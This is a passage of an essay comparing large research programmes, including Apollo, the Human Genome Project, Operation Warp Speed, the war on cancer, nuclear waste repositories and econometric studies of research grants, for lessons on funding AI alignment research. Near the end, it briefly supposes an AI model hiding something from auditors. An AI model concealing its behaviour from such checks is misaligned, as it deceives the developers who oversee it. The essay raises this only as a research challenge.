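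NASA's *What Made Apollo A Success* attributes the spacecraft's reliability mainly to the depth and breadth of testing. Engineers tested prototypes to check each design, then tested every flight item for manufacturing errors. Testing could itself be dangerous. A National Academies presentation describes a ground rehearsal in January 1967 in which a fire in a capsule filled with pure oxygen killed three astronauts. NASA redesigned the capsule and did not fly a crew in it until October 1968.

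The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the cost at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. That is far above the Congressional Research Service's figure of $98 billion in 2008 dollars, mostly because the Planetary Society adjusts for inflation with NASA's own index of aerospace costs. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, when engineers still had the hardest problems to solve. About 400,000 people worked on the programme at its height, most of them for contractors.

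Throughout the 1960s, most Americans did not believe Apollo was worth its cost, according to *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003). The one exception was a poll taken around the landing in July 1969, when only 53 per cent thought it was. The day before the launch, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy brought 25 poor Black families and two mule-drawn wagons to the space centre. *Grounding the Space Race* (Maher, 2018) recounts that he told reporters NASA's scientists should be working on the problems of society. By April 1970, 56 per cent of the public said the landing had not been worth the money and 39 per cent said it had, according to a Harris survey reported in The New Atlantis. Opinion later improved, and 77 per cent approved of the expense in a 1989 poll cited by Scientific American.

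NASA therefore needed support from Congress, not from a majority of the public. James Webb, who ran the agency, treated winning political support as part of his job. NASA spread contracts around the country and put its new centre for crewed flight near Houston, the home of the congressman whose subcommittee controlled the agency's budget. Lambright accepts that these decisions also had good technical grounds.

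Apollo achieved what Kennedy asked for and little more. After six landings, NASA told Congress that it had accomplished the programme's objectives and needed no more money. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, and Dreier gives 2028 as the projected date of the next landing. A permanent base was never part of the goal, and supporters who had hoped for one were bitterly disappointed, as The Space Review's *Coping with the closing* describes.

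### The human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a technique that already worked. Frederick Sanger had published a way of reading DNA in 1977, and laboratories all over the world used it, although it could read only a few hundred chemical letters at a time. The project aimed to read all of the roughly three billion letters in the human genome within fifteen years for about $3 billion, and most of the work was making Sanger's method faster, cheaper and more automatic.

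Success was easy to define for the Human Genome Project. The finished sequence had to contain no more than one error per 10,000 letters and cover nearly all the gene-containing parts of the genome. Scientists could check its accuracy by reading a stretch again. They practised on smaller genomes, finishing yeast in 1996 and a roundworm in 1998. In April 2003 the project announced that it had met its standard, at a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

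Twenty centres in six countries, employing thousands of people, shared the work. They mostly cut the genome into large pieces, worked out where each piece belonged, and then read it. In 1998 a private rival, Celera, set out to break up the whole genome at once and have computers put the fragments in order. Competition made both sides hurry, and they announced rough drafts together in June 2000.

The users were biologists, who had wanted the sequence from the start and could get it for free. In 1996 the project's leaders had agreed to put new stretches online within a day of assembling them. The sequence still lacked about 8 per cent of the genome, in repetitive regions that the old machines could not read reliably. In 2022 another group of scientists filled these gaps.

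The medical results came more slowly and were much less complete. In 2000, President Clinton predicted that the genome would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most human diseases. Ten years later Francis Collins, who had led the American part of the project, acknowledged that it had not yet directly affected most people's health care. One reason is that common illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease usually involve hundreds of genetic differences, each with a tiny effect, as well as diet and other circumstances. Even when a single gene causes a disease, doctors can identify the gene without knowing how to repair it.

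The genome project has still brought medical benefits. Doctors now use sequencing to diagnose many rare diseases and to choose drugs for some cancers. In 2023, twenty years after the project ended, British and American regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that edits a genetic switch. Researchers had discovered the switch's role by comparing the genomes of many people. The treatment costs about $2 million per patient in the United States.

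Reading the genome was one problem, and solving it still left researchers with the thousands of different problems involved in curing disease. Interpretability research could disappoint people in the same way. A complete account of what each part of an AI model computes would be a great achievement, but developers would still have to work out how to change the model's behaviour.

### Covid-19 vaccines

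Operation Warp Speed also built on years of earlier research. Two of its six vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. In these vaccines, the mRNA makes the body's cells produce a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. For years injected mRNA had caused too much inflammation to be useful. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of mRNA's chemical letters largely prevented this. By the time the programme began, other researchers had developed tiny droplets of fat to carry the mRNA into cells.

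Scientists also knew which piece of the virus to use. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein, which changes shape in the process. By 2017, researchers studying MERS, a related disease, had worked out how to hold the spike in its original shape, which antibodies need to recognise. When Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, vaccine designers could apply the same method almost at once. Moderna, a small American company, gave its first volunteer a dose in March, two months before the government announced Warp Speed.

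Warp Speed chose its six vaccine candidates so that a flaw in one technology would not ruin all of them. Two used mRNA, two used a harmless virus as a carrier, and two contained the coronavirus's spike protein. A drug company normally waits for trial results before it pays for large-scale production. To avoid that delay, Warp Speed paid companies to equip factories and make doses during the trials. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose its money and throw the doses away, but the trials could still be as large as usual.

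Advance purchases worked differently. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its vaccine. Pfizer paid for its own development and took the risk of failure, but it knew it would have a buyer. Moderna had less money to risk, so the government gave it nearly $1 billion for development and agreed to spend another $1.5 billion on doses. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $18 billion to the whole programme. Most of the people doing the work were employees of the companies or their contractors.

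The FDA had decided in June that a successful vaccine would have to reduce disease by at least 50 per cent compared with a placebo. In Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people, 162 people who received the placebo fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 8 who received the vaccine. As the groups were about the same size, this meant a reduction of 95 per cent (1 − 8/162). Moderna's result was 94 per cent. The trials took only months partly because so many people were catching the virus.

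By the end of February 2021 the FDA had authorised three of the six vaccines. It authorised a fourth in 2022 and never authorised the other two. Parallel manufacturing also had failures. For example, a factory in Baltimore spoiled about 15 million doses by mixing up ingredients from two vaccines. The full 300 million doses took until spring 2021.

Getting people vaccinated was harder than making the vaccines. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020, but fewer than 3 million had received a dose by then, mainly because supplies were short and local health services were not ready. Later the problem was persuading people to take the vaccines. Warp Speed could buy doses for everyone, but it had no comparable way to increase demand. By May 2023 about 81 per cent of Americans had had at least one dose and about 70 per cent had completed the first course, but only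 17 per cent had taken the updated booster. New variants made the case for boosters harder to explain, because vaccinated people often caught the virus even though they were still well protected against severe illness.

### How the programmes score on the five conditions

The table applies the five conditions from the previous section, with separate scores for the genome sequence and the medical benefits that politicians and scientists promised from it.

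| Programme | Embodied fix | Agreed measure | Technical core | Quick tests that hold in practice | Willing user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Moon landing | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Genome sequence | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Medical benefits of the genome | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial |
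| Covid-19 vaccines | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Government strong, public partial |

The bomb programme had the weakest technical core of the programmes that succeeded. In 1942 its scientists had small laboratory versions of the separation methods, but no existing bomb to improve. The government made up for this by paying for several methods at full scale, which few governments would do in peacetime. Hindsight also raises the scores. In November 1942 DuPont's managers told Groves that the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low, which was a sensible judgement on the evidence they had.

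Apollo gets only a partial score for an embodied fix because its spacecraft could not operate without highly trained astronauts and a large ground staff. This did not hold the programme back, since NASA both built and used the spacecraft and already employed the experts. An AI safety method that only its inventors can operate might likewise succeed in their own laboratory but be of little use to the rest of the industry.

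### Who controlled the bomb

The Manhattan Project met its technical goal but left open the political question of who would control the bomb and how. Some of its scientists had tried to answer this before the first test. In June 1945 a committee at its Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a report on what would happen after the war.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its lead for long, because foreign scientists already knew the basic facts and the Soviet Union probably had uranium of its own. A larger stockpile would not protect American cities from a surprise attack, and might tempt a frightened enemy to strike first. Only an international agreement could prevent such attacks, and that required trust. The committee feared that bombing Japan without warning would destroy this trust,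 so it proposed demonstrating the weapon to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island.

For readers who thought an agreement was impossible, the committee also argued that the United States should delay the coming arms race by keeping the bomb secret while it built up its own stockpile. Both arguments were reasons for the government not to rush to use the bomb. Military censors inked out one sentence of the report and changed others.

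Officials did consider a demonstration. The Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, worried that the bomb might not go off or that the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area. Its scientific advisers, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence, concluded that no demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender. On 21 June the committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Martin and Halina see this as typical, because the experts who create a technology often have little influence over the people who decide how to use it. That is fair, but the experts in this case also disagreed with each other.

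Scientists had more success with domestic law. After the war many of them campaigned against a bill they thought would keep nuclear research under military control, and in 1946 Congress put it under a civilian commission instead. In June 1946 the United States proposed a world authority that would license and inspect nuclear projects, but offered to give up its own bombs only in stages, as the controls came into force. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and refused to give up its veto at the United Nations. Neither side compromised, and the plan for international control had failed by early 1947.

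The Franck committee had estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

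## Where research money achieved less: poverty, schooling, cancer and nuclear waste

During and after Apollo, American officials hoped to repeat its success on domestic problems. Four of these efforts fell short, each for a different reason. Congress knew how to cut child poverty but did not agree to keep doing it. Education researchers found methods that worked in one school but much less well in the next. Cancer researchers had a goal that everyone shared, but they understood too little about the disease. Nuclear engineers designed a waste repository that the chosen state refused to accept.

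### Poverty

In the 1960s many officials expected the methods behind missiles and Moon rockets to work in poor city districts. *Into the Wild Blue Yonder* (von Hoffman, 2011) traces this hope to systems analysis, a set of mathematical planning methods that researchers had developed for the Air Force. In August 1965 President Johnson ordered the whole federal government to adopt the Defense Department's planning and budgeting system. At the new housing department, an official named William Ross had to use it to compare the government's housing programmes. Ross could estimate the costs, but he could not put numbers on many of the benefits. He published his method in an economics journal and asked readers for help.

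In June 1966 the government brought almost 50 outside experts, many of them from defence and technology firms, to a three-week meeting on science and cities. They proposed mass-produced cheap housing and a computer-controlled transport system for 10,000 vehicles, but they found few existing technologies that a city could use straight away. A year earlier, Robert Weaver, who ran federal housing policy, had warned that methods suited to "closed systems" such as weapons production might fail in a city, where residents choose where to live and which services to use, and where many politicians share power. By the time of the meeting, however, he too was calling for a technological effort like the one behind space and weapons.

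Nelson's 1977 book grew out of disappointment with this kind of work. He had worked at the RAND Corporation, where much of systems analysis began, and thought that three groups of experts each had part of an answer. Policy analysts compared the costs and benefits of options, as if the government were a single person with clear goals. Specialists in organisation blamed badly designed agencies. Scientists and engineers blamed a lack of technology. None of them had much to offer when people disagreed about the goal or when nobody knew what would work.

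A lack of studies does not explain the limited progress on social problems. Banfield (1977), in *Policy Science as Metaphysical Madness*, put federal spending on applied social science at about $235 million in 1965 and described rapid growth over the next decade. City governments also hired many kinds of consultants. *Not Well Advised*, which began as a review of university work on urban problems, tried to explain why so much of their advice was useless or unused.

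Events in 2021 provide a rough test of how much a lack of knowledge was to blame. In March 2021 Congress raised the child tax credit, a payment to families, from at most $2,000 a year per child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones. It also gave the full amount to parents whose earnings had been too low to qualify for it. Four months later the tax authority was sending monthly payments for about 60 million children. Child poverty fell from 9.7 per cent in 2020 to 5.2 per cent in 2021, the lowest rate on record, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Expansions to Child Tax Credit Contributed to 46% Decline in Child Poverty* (2022). Other pandemic aid, including stimulus payments, also helped.

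The larger credit expired at the end of the year. The government still knew how to send the payments, but Democrats needed all 50 of their senators to renew the credit, and Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused, partly because the money also went to parents who did not work. Child poverty rose to 12.4 per cent in 2022 and was 13.4 per cent in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026).

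These rates come from the Supplemental Poverty Measure, which counts tax credits and food aid as income. The official measure counts neither, so it showed child poverty falling by only 0.7 percentage points in 2021. In 2026 officials found coding errors in the supplemental measure, but *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) reports that correcting them changed the overall rates by at most 0.3 percentage points. A bigger complication is that the supplemental poverty line rises with living standards. According to *Simplifying SPM Poverty Thresholds* (2026), this yearly updating is the main reason the two measures have diverged since 2022. The updating may account for some of the recent figures, but it is much too gradual to explain why child poverty more than doubled in one year.

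The argument over renewing the credit was partly about facts. Some economists predicted that about 1.5 million parents would stop working if it became permanent. Studies of the 2021 payments found little effect on employment, although families may respond differently to payments they expect to last. People also disagreed about whether a government should support children whose parents could work but choose not to, and no study can settle that.

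Older Americans had already benefited from a political decision to raise Social Security pensions. In 1966, 28.5 per cent of people aged 65 and over were poor by the official measure. By 1974 the figure was 14.6 per cent, and the Congressional Research Service attributes the fall mainly to the larger pensions. Congress never let the increases lapse, and the rate in 2025 was 9.8 per cent.

Cash does not solve every problem Nelson meant by "the ghetto", which included bad schools, crime and poor health as well as low incomes. In a trial called Baby's First Years, researchers gave one group of low-income American mothers $333 a month and another group $20. When the children were four, they found no clear differences between the groups in language, behaviour or brain activity. Both groups had also received pandemic aid, which may have hidden an effect. Still, the trial suggests that a government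 can know how to raise a family's income without knowing how to improve a child's development.

### Schooling

Nelson thought that a lack of knowledge was a much bigger obstacle in education. According to Nelson, even people who understand schools well cannot predict in detail how a new teaching method will turn out, or reliably find out from a small, cheap pilot. If the method works, they may not know whether the cause was the materials, the teacher's manner or the mix of children. A second school that copies the method may leave out the essential part or lack some condition that nobody noticed in the first.

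Evaluation is slow as well, because the lasting effects of a new teaching method may take years to appear. It may also require weighing different kinds of effect against each other. For instance, a reading course could raise test scores but make children less keen on books, and parents might disagree about whether that was an improvement.

Teachers also have no dominant technique to build on. They know many sensible practices, but few experts believe in a foolproof recipe for a good lesson. Nelson knew of no classroom device as powerful as the machine that delivers and monitors anaesthesia. ASU News reports that Sarewitz and Nelson went further, claiming there was no compelling evidence that reading instruction had improved, even over a century.

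Research had not filled the gap. Large statistical studies showed that children did better when their parents were richer and better educated, which does not help a school teach the children it has. The studies also showed that trained and experienced teachers got better results, but did not show what those teachers did differently. A 1999 National Research Council report advised teachers to engage with pupils' existing ideas about how the world works. Nelson considered this useful but very vague compared with the lime-juice remedy for scurvy. Brain science was more precise, but only because its experiments were far removed from a noisy classroom.

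This is largely because a teacher has to manage how 25 or 30 children affect one another, and much of the skill involved is hard to put into words. Standard lessons and computer programs might reduce the problem. Nelson compared them to shoes, which come in a manageable number of sizes that suit most people, but he doubted that the same would be true of education.

Since then, randomised trials have shown that researchers can learn more about teaching than Nelson's account suggests. Such trials usually report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely pupils' scores are spread. An effect of 0.1 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 54 per cent of it, and an effect of 0.4 to ahead of about 66 per cent. In 2000 the National Reading Panel, appointed at the request of Congress, reviewed experiments on systematic phonics, which teaches children how letters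 correspond to sounds, and found an average effect of about 0.4. In 2020 the economists Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan combined 96 randomised trials of tutoring and found an average effect of 0.37.

Those are large effects, and neither method requires exceptional talent to deliver. But effects tend to be smaller in larger programmes. The education economist Matthew Kraft collected 747 randomised trials of many kinds of school programme and found a median effect of 0.10, but only 0.03 in trials with more than 2,000 pupils. In the tutoring trials that most resembled large American school programmes, Kraft and two colleagues found effects between a third and a half of the average for all tutoring trials. Some of the difference probably arises because researchers publish small trials mainly when the results are good. The rest suggests that Nelson was right about how hard it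 is to repeat a success elsewhere.

Smaller classes show how this can happen. In the late 1980s Tennessee randomly assigned more than 11,000 young children to classes of different sizes, and those in classes of 13 to 17 pupils scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those in classes of 22 to 25. California then paid schools throughout the state to reduce their early classes to 20. Schools needed thousands more teachers and hired many who were not fully qualified. Evaluators could not find a clear benefit to pupils. Tennessee's result was sound, but it depended on having enough good teachers, and California had run out of them.

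Sometimes a programme's measured effect also changes over time. Reading Recovery gives daily one-to-one lessons to six-year-olds who struggle to read. A large American trial found an immediate effect size of 0.37. A later study by some of the same researchers compared children who had just qualified for the programme with children who had just missed it. Three or four years after the lessons, at the age of nine or ten, those who had taken part were doing worse. The researchers could trace only a minority of the children, so the second result is not strong evidence, but the reversal is still unsettling.

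Phonics has had a better record on a large scale. In 2013 Mississippi passed a law that required early help for weak readers and made many of those who failed a test repeat third grade. The state also trained teachers and sent coaches into schools. Its nine- and ten-year-olds rose from 49th among the states in reading in 2013 to 9th in 2024. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from phonics, because the state changed several things at once. Holding back the weakest pupils may also have raised the average. Sarewitz and Nelson's claim about a century without progress now looks too pessimistic for early reading, though it still seems about right for most of what schools do.

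### Cancer

In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for money to attack cancer with the kind of effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon". In December he signed the National Cancer Act, which authorised nearly $1.6 billion over three years and let the head of the National Cancer Institute send a budget request directly to the president. Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's bicentennial. The programme had money, a powerful sponsor and a goal hardly anyone opposed. But the biologist Sol Spiegelman compared it to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's law of gravity.

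Spiegelman was right. In 1971 nobody knew what made a normal cell turn cancerous. The Institute was already spending heavily to find viruses that caused human cancers, hoping to make vaccines against them, but most common cancers turned out not to come from viruses. In 1976 researchers in San Francisco showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus was an altered copy of a gene that healthy birds carry, which suggested that cancer could come from damage to the body's own genes. In 1986 the statistician John Bailar and a colleague, Elaine Smith, calculated that the cancer death rate, adjusted for the ageing of the population, had risen since 1950, and concluded that the country was losing the war on cancer.

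Progress came later than the sponsors had hoped. The adjusted death rate fell 34 per cent, from a peak of about 215 per 100,000 people in 1991 to about 142 in 2023. People smoked less, doctors found some cancers earlier, and treatments improved. About 70 per cent of patients now survive at least five years, compared with about half in the mid-1970s. Even so, the American Cancer Society expected about 626,000 Americans to die of cancer in 2026.

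The average hides big differences between cancers. About three-quarters of men whose testicular cancer has spread to distant parts of the body survive for five years. At the same stage, the figure is about a third for breast cancer and about 3 per cent for pancreatic cancer. More research money does not explain the difference, because breast cancer has received far more of it than testicular cancer.

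Luck partly explains why drugs cure some cancers more often than others. Testicular cancer and Hodgkin's lymphoma are unusually sensitive to drugs that damage dividing cells, so doctors could cure many patients without understanding either disease well. A biophysicist discovered cisplatin, the main drug for testicular cancer, after noticing that platinum electrodes stopped bacteria from dividing. Most tumours of the breast, lung or pancreas respond less completely. They contain many different mutations, so a drug that kills most of the cells can leave behind a few resistant ones that multiply.

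Some cancers also have a simpler cause to attack. A single faulty gene drives chronic myeloid leukaemia, and in 2001 American regulators approved Gleevec, which blocks the protein that gene makes. A virus causes nearly all cervical cancer, and girls in England who were vaccinated against it at 12 or 13 later had an 87 per cent lower rate of the disease than unvaccinated women. Nelson (2007), in *How Medical Know-how Progresses*, still regarded Gleevec as an exception, because researchers found most new cancer drugs by something close to trial and error. Since then, researchers have designed many more drugs for particular mutations, and others that help the immune system attack tumours. These drugs have greatly improved survival in melanoma and some lung cancers.

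In 1992, after lobbying by a coalition of patients led by a lawyer, Fran Visco, Congress gave the US Army $210 million for breast cancer research. *Saving Science* (Sarewitz, 2016) recounts that the National Cancer Institute had told the patients that scientists set their own priorities, while an army general promised them a mission and a say in planning it. Patients helped choose the projects. The programme's first grants funded work that reviewers at the National Institutes of Health had repeatedly rejected, and this work led to Herceptin, one of the most important breast cancer drugs in decades.

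Twenty years later Visco was frustrated. The Army could make unusual grants, but it could not coordinate universities, companies and other agencies as the Defense Department does when it wants a new aircraft. She thought most of the money had helped scientists' careers more than patients. Sarewitz concludes that the programme needed more control over everyone involved. That would probably have helped, but the biology would still have been difficult. Herceptin works against tumours that make too much of one protein, and only about a fifth of breast cancers do.

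### Nuclear waste

Used reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Since the 1950s most experts have favoured burying it deep underground. Engineers have detailed plans to seal the fuel in corrosion-resistant metal containers, place them in tunnels hundreds of metres down, and eventually close the tunnels. The United States and Finland both began looking for a site in the early 1980s.

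A 1982 American law told the Department of Energy to compare several sites and start collecting spent fuel from power companies by January 1998. Every state with a candidate site objected. In 1987 Congress ended the comparison and ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power stations and little influence in Congress. Nevadans called the law the "Screw Nevada bill". Their governor rejected the site in 2002, as the law allowed, and Congress overruled him. Nevada's Harry Reid, by then one of the most powerful members of the Senate, opposed the project, and President Obama had opposed it as a candidate. Obama's administration tried to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the work the next year.

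Finland gave the local council an absolute veto. Posiva, a company owned by the firms that produce the waste, investigated several places and settled on Eurajoki, a municipality on the west coast that already had two reactors. Posiva agreed to rent an old manor house from the municipality and lend it money for a new home for elderly people. In January 2000 the council voted 20 to 7 for the repository, and in 2001 parliament approved it by 159 votes to 3.

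| | Yucca Mountain, United States | Onkalo, Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Site chosen | By Congress in 1987 | By Posiva, with the council's consent in 2000 |
| Could local opponents stop it? | Nevada could object, but Congress could overrule it | Yes |
| Planned capacity | 70,000 tonnes | 6,500 tonnes |
| Cost | About $15 billion spent; a 2008 estimate put the full cost at $96 billion | About €1 billion to build and roughly €5 billion over a century |
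| Progress | An exploratory tunnel, but no permission to build | Construction permit in 2015; trial run began in 2024 |

Onkalo has also been delayed. Posiva applied for an operating licence in 2021. The safety review was due by the end of 2023 but ran at least two years late, and at the end of 2025 the repository still held no used fuel. In the United States, about 90,000 tonnes of used fuel remain at power stations and other sites. Courts have made the government pay power companies more than $10 billion for failing to collect it.

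The two designs are similar but not identical. Onkalo lies more than 400 metres down in ancient, hard rock, and its copper canisters will sit in clay that swells when wet. Yucca Mountain is volcanic rock, and its tunnels would be about 300 metres below the surface but well above the water table. Scientists disagreed about how quickly rainwater would reach the containers, so Nevada had technical as well as political grounds for objecting. However, in 2015 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished reviewing the design and found that it met nearly all the safety requirements. The main unmet requirements were rights to the land and water, some of which only Congress or Nevada could provide.

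Finland is also a small country where people trust the authorities more than Americans do, and Eurajoki was used to living beside reactors. A better comparison may be the repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico, where the US government has buried waste from nuclear weapons production in a salt bed since 1999. Carlsbad's leaders had invited the project because the town was losing mining jobs. The repository closed for almost three years after a fire and a radiation leak in 2014, then reopened with the town's support. The same federal department failed in Nevada and succeeded in New Mexico, which makes local consent a more convincing explanation than national character.

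### Three causes of failure

The four cases suggest three causes of failure: weak science, disputed goals and unwilling institutions. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether anyone has solved the problem somewhere. Congress roughly halved child poverty for a year, and Finland dug a nuclear waste repository, so a lack of research was not the main obstacle in either case. By contrast, in 1971 no hospital could cure breast cancer once it had spread, however much money or authority it had.

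Weak science was the main obstacle in both cancer and schooling, but the remedies differed. Cancer researchers needed decades of basic biology, and sponsors who would fund it without promising a cure by a national anniversary. Education researchers needed large trials that lasted for years, and methods that ordinary teachers could use in ordinary schools. Long-term research can succeed even when nobody can predict how long it will take. In 2007 Nelson cited cystic fibrosis as a disease that scientists could not cure even though they knew its genetic cause. There is still no cure, but in 2019, thirty years after scientists discovered the gene, American regulators approved a drug combination that helps most patients.

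The larger child tax credit ended because people disagreed about its goals. It needed a lasting majority, like the one behind Social Security. Research showing how many parents would stop working could have helped a little, but a compromise, such as a smaller credit with some conditions, might have helped more.

At Yucca Mountain, the problem was an unwilling institution, the state of Nevada. Most Nevadans presumably wanted the country's nuclear waste to go somewhere safe, but did not want to live near it. The government needed to give Nevada a real right to refuse, compensate it for the burden, and keep other sites available in case it said no. A federal commission recommended a consent-based approach in 2012, after most of the money had been spent. An AI developer asked to delay a product for safety checks is in a similar position to Nevada, because the delay would hurt the developer and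 mostly benefit other people.

Most problems have more than one cause. Poor children need better teaching as well as money, and Nevada's objections would have been weaker if the geology had been simpler. The causes can also reinforce each other. People who dislike a policy have a reason to dispute the science behind it, and they can do so more easily when the science is uncertain.

Famous cases can also mislead. Writers remember the Moon landing and the ghetto because the contrast is so striking, and they tend to forget cases that don't fit it. From 1946 to 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. The project had a clear goal, a military customer and plenty of engineers, but no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power. Lead exposure was a social problem that harmed poor city children most, yet regulation solved much of it without a famous programme.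 Governments took lead out of petrol, and the average amount of lead in American children's blood has fallen by more than 90 per cent since the 1970s. The verdict on a programme also depends on when someone gives it. Bailar and Smith judged the war on cancer five years before the death rate began to fall.

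## What statistical studies show about large research programmes

Economists have tried to look beyond famous cases by measuring patents, jobs and output across many places and grants. Their main difficulty is that governments favour the best laboratories and the most promising fields, which would probably have done well anyway. If Los Angeles won space contracts and then grew, the contracts may have caused the growth, or NASA may have picked a city that was about to boom. The best studies therefore use funding that was given out for reasons unrelated to the recipients' prospects.

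### Research contracts in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid American companies and universities to do military research, including work on radar and penicillin. It also ran the research on the atomic bomb until the army took over. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) uses data on every invention that OSRD funded to compare fields and counties that received a lot of this money with others that received little, before and after the war.

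Clusters of inventors and firms grew up where OSRD had spent heavily, working on the same technologies it had funded. These places had more new high-tech companies and more jobs, and the difference lasted until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat think the clusters kept growing because skilled people and firms attract others like them.

The comparison works only if the places OSRD favoured would otherwise have developed like the rest. This is open to doubt, because OSRD was in a hurry and chose contractors who were already good. Comparing each place with its own past removes any fixed advantage, but not one that would have grown anyway. The Cold War also brought new military contracts to many of the same places, so it is hard to say how much of the later growth came from OSRD funding.

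In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat note that people who want to copy wartime research often cite the Manhattan Project instead of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). OSRD is arguably the more useful model for alignment because it pursued dozens of separate goals under one agency.

### The space race and local growth

Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, studied whether NASA's contracts made American manufacturing grow. NASA sought out firms with promising technology, so the places that won contracts might have grown faster anyway. To correct for this, they used the Soviet space programme, whose engineers needed similar technology but had no reason to consider which American cities were thriving.

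Kantor and Whalley used software to compare the wording of declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology with that of American patents from before 1958. This identified industries in particular counties that already had the right skills before the race to the Moon. They then followed 19 industries in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. They measured how much faster the space industries (transport equipment and electronics) grew in counties with those skills than in counties without them, and subtracted the same difference for other industries. Before 1958 the groups had been growing at about the same rate, which supports the method.

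Kantor and Whalley reported in *Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025) that the favoured industries grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to the others in employment, output and capital. But they did not become noticeably more productive, and other industries in the same county did not benefit. Each dollar of NASA spending added about 30 cents to local output. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, puts the usual figure for government spending at 60 to 80 cents.

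The exact figure deserves some caution because a draft of the same paper (Kantor and Whalley 2023) put the gain at $1.60 per dollar, more than five times the later figure. The draft compared this with an estimate of $1.80 for other spending. Apollo's estimated return therefore fell from about the same as that of ordinary spending to about half as much. Neither version shows the exceptional return that people often attribute to Apollo.

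The study could also miss some benefits. It covers manufacturing and NASA's large contractors, but not universities or NASA's own research centres, where more of the basic research probably took place. Because it compares counties, it cannot detect a benefit that reaches every county equally. For example, if NASA's purchases made computer chips cheaper for everyone, the favoured counties would gain no advantage over the rest.

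Kantor and Whalley, like Gross and Sampat, found that places which received research money grew. The two pairs differ over whether that growth spread and led to further growth. Kantor explains the difference by saying that Apollo mostly combined and sped up existing ideas. Radar and mass-produced penicillin were newer and had more uses outside the original programme, which may be why the wartime money had a larger effect.

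### Medical and energy grants

Economists can treat some grant decisions at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as something close to a lottery. Expert panels score each application, and each institute then funds its applications in order of rank until the money runs out. An application just above the cut-off is hardly better than one just below it, so luck largely decides which of the two is funded.

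Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, applied this method to whole areas of research, such as cell signalling in cancer. Suppose ten applications in one area fall close to the cut-off. On average five would win, but if seven happen to win, the area gets two grants' worth of extra money. The economists counted the patents that drug and biotechnology companies later took out in areas with and without such windfalls.

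An extra $10 million in medical research grants produced 2.7 more company patents. Half of these patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so a manager who judged each grant only by progress on its intended disease would miss half of them. This is an argument for giving researchers some freedom even within a mission.

Patents are a weak measure of medical progress, because a patented invention may not cure anyone and most patents are worth little. Azoulay and colleagues used them because patents cite scientific papers, which name the grants that funded them. A fall in deaths is hard to trace to one grant. Myers (2023), in *The Economics of Science*, reports an estimate that each dollar of NIH money leads to between $0.40 and $1.70 of drug revenue. That range is too wide to show whether the grants pay for themselves commercially, and it leaves out the value of better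 health.

Myers and Lauren Lanahan studied a more directed programme, in which the US Department of Energy tells small firms what kinds of invention it wants. Some states top up these federal grants by 25 to 100 per cent, so the technologies that local firms happen to work on get extra money for reasons unrelated to their promise. An additional $1 million led to about three more patents worldwide, and the firms that received the grants owned only a quarter of them. Energy grants look ten times as productive as medical ones on these figures, but the comparison is unreliable because the two studies count patents differently and small firms work closer to the market than university biologists. The study does show that research aimed at a chosen target can help many people who never received the money.

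### What patents and output leave out

None of these measures shows whether a mission reached its goal. Apollo's goal was to land astronauts on the Moon, not to raise manufacturing output, and Whalley agrees that people should judge a mission by the value of completing it. By that test, Apollo succeeded despite its modest effect on the economy. The war on cancer could have been failing in 1986 even if it had produced thousands of patents by then.

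Economists measure by-products because a statistical comparison needs many cases, and there are thousands of medical grants but only one Moon landing. Whether a programme reached its goal is a single fact about it, and explaining why it did or didn't takes the kind of history given in the last two sections.

The studies also cover only work that governments chose to fund. The NIH comparison is between proposals just above and just below the funding line, all of which reviewers took seriously. It can show what slightly more money does for respectable research in an established field, but not what $10 billion would do for a problem that most reviewers think is hopeless or that has too few experts to form a panel. Some parts of alignment may be like that. A large programme could produce hundreds of papers on auditing and still leave developers unable to tell whether a model is hiding something.

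### Mazzucato and her critics

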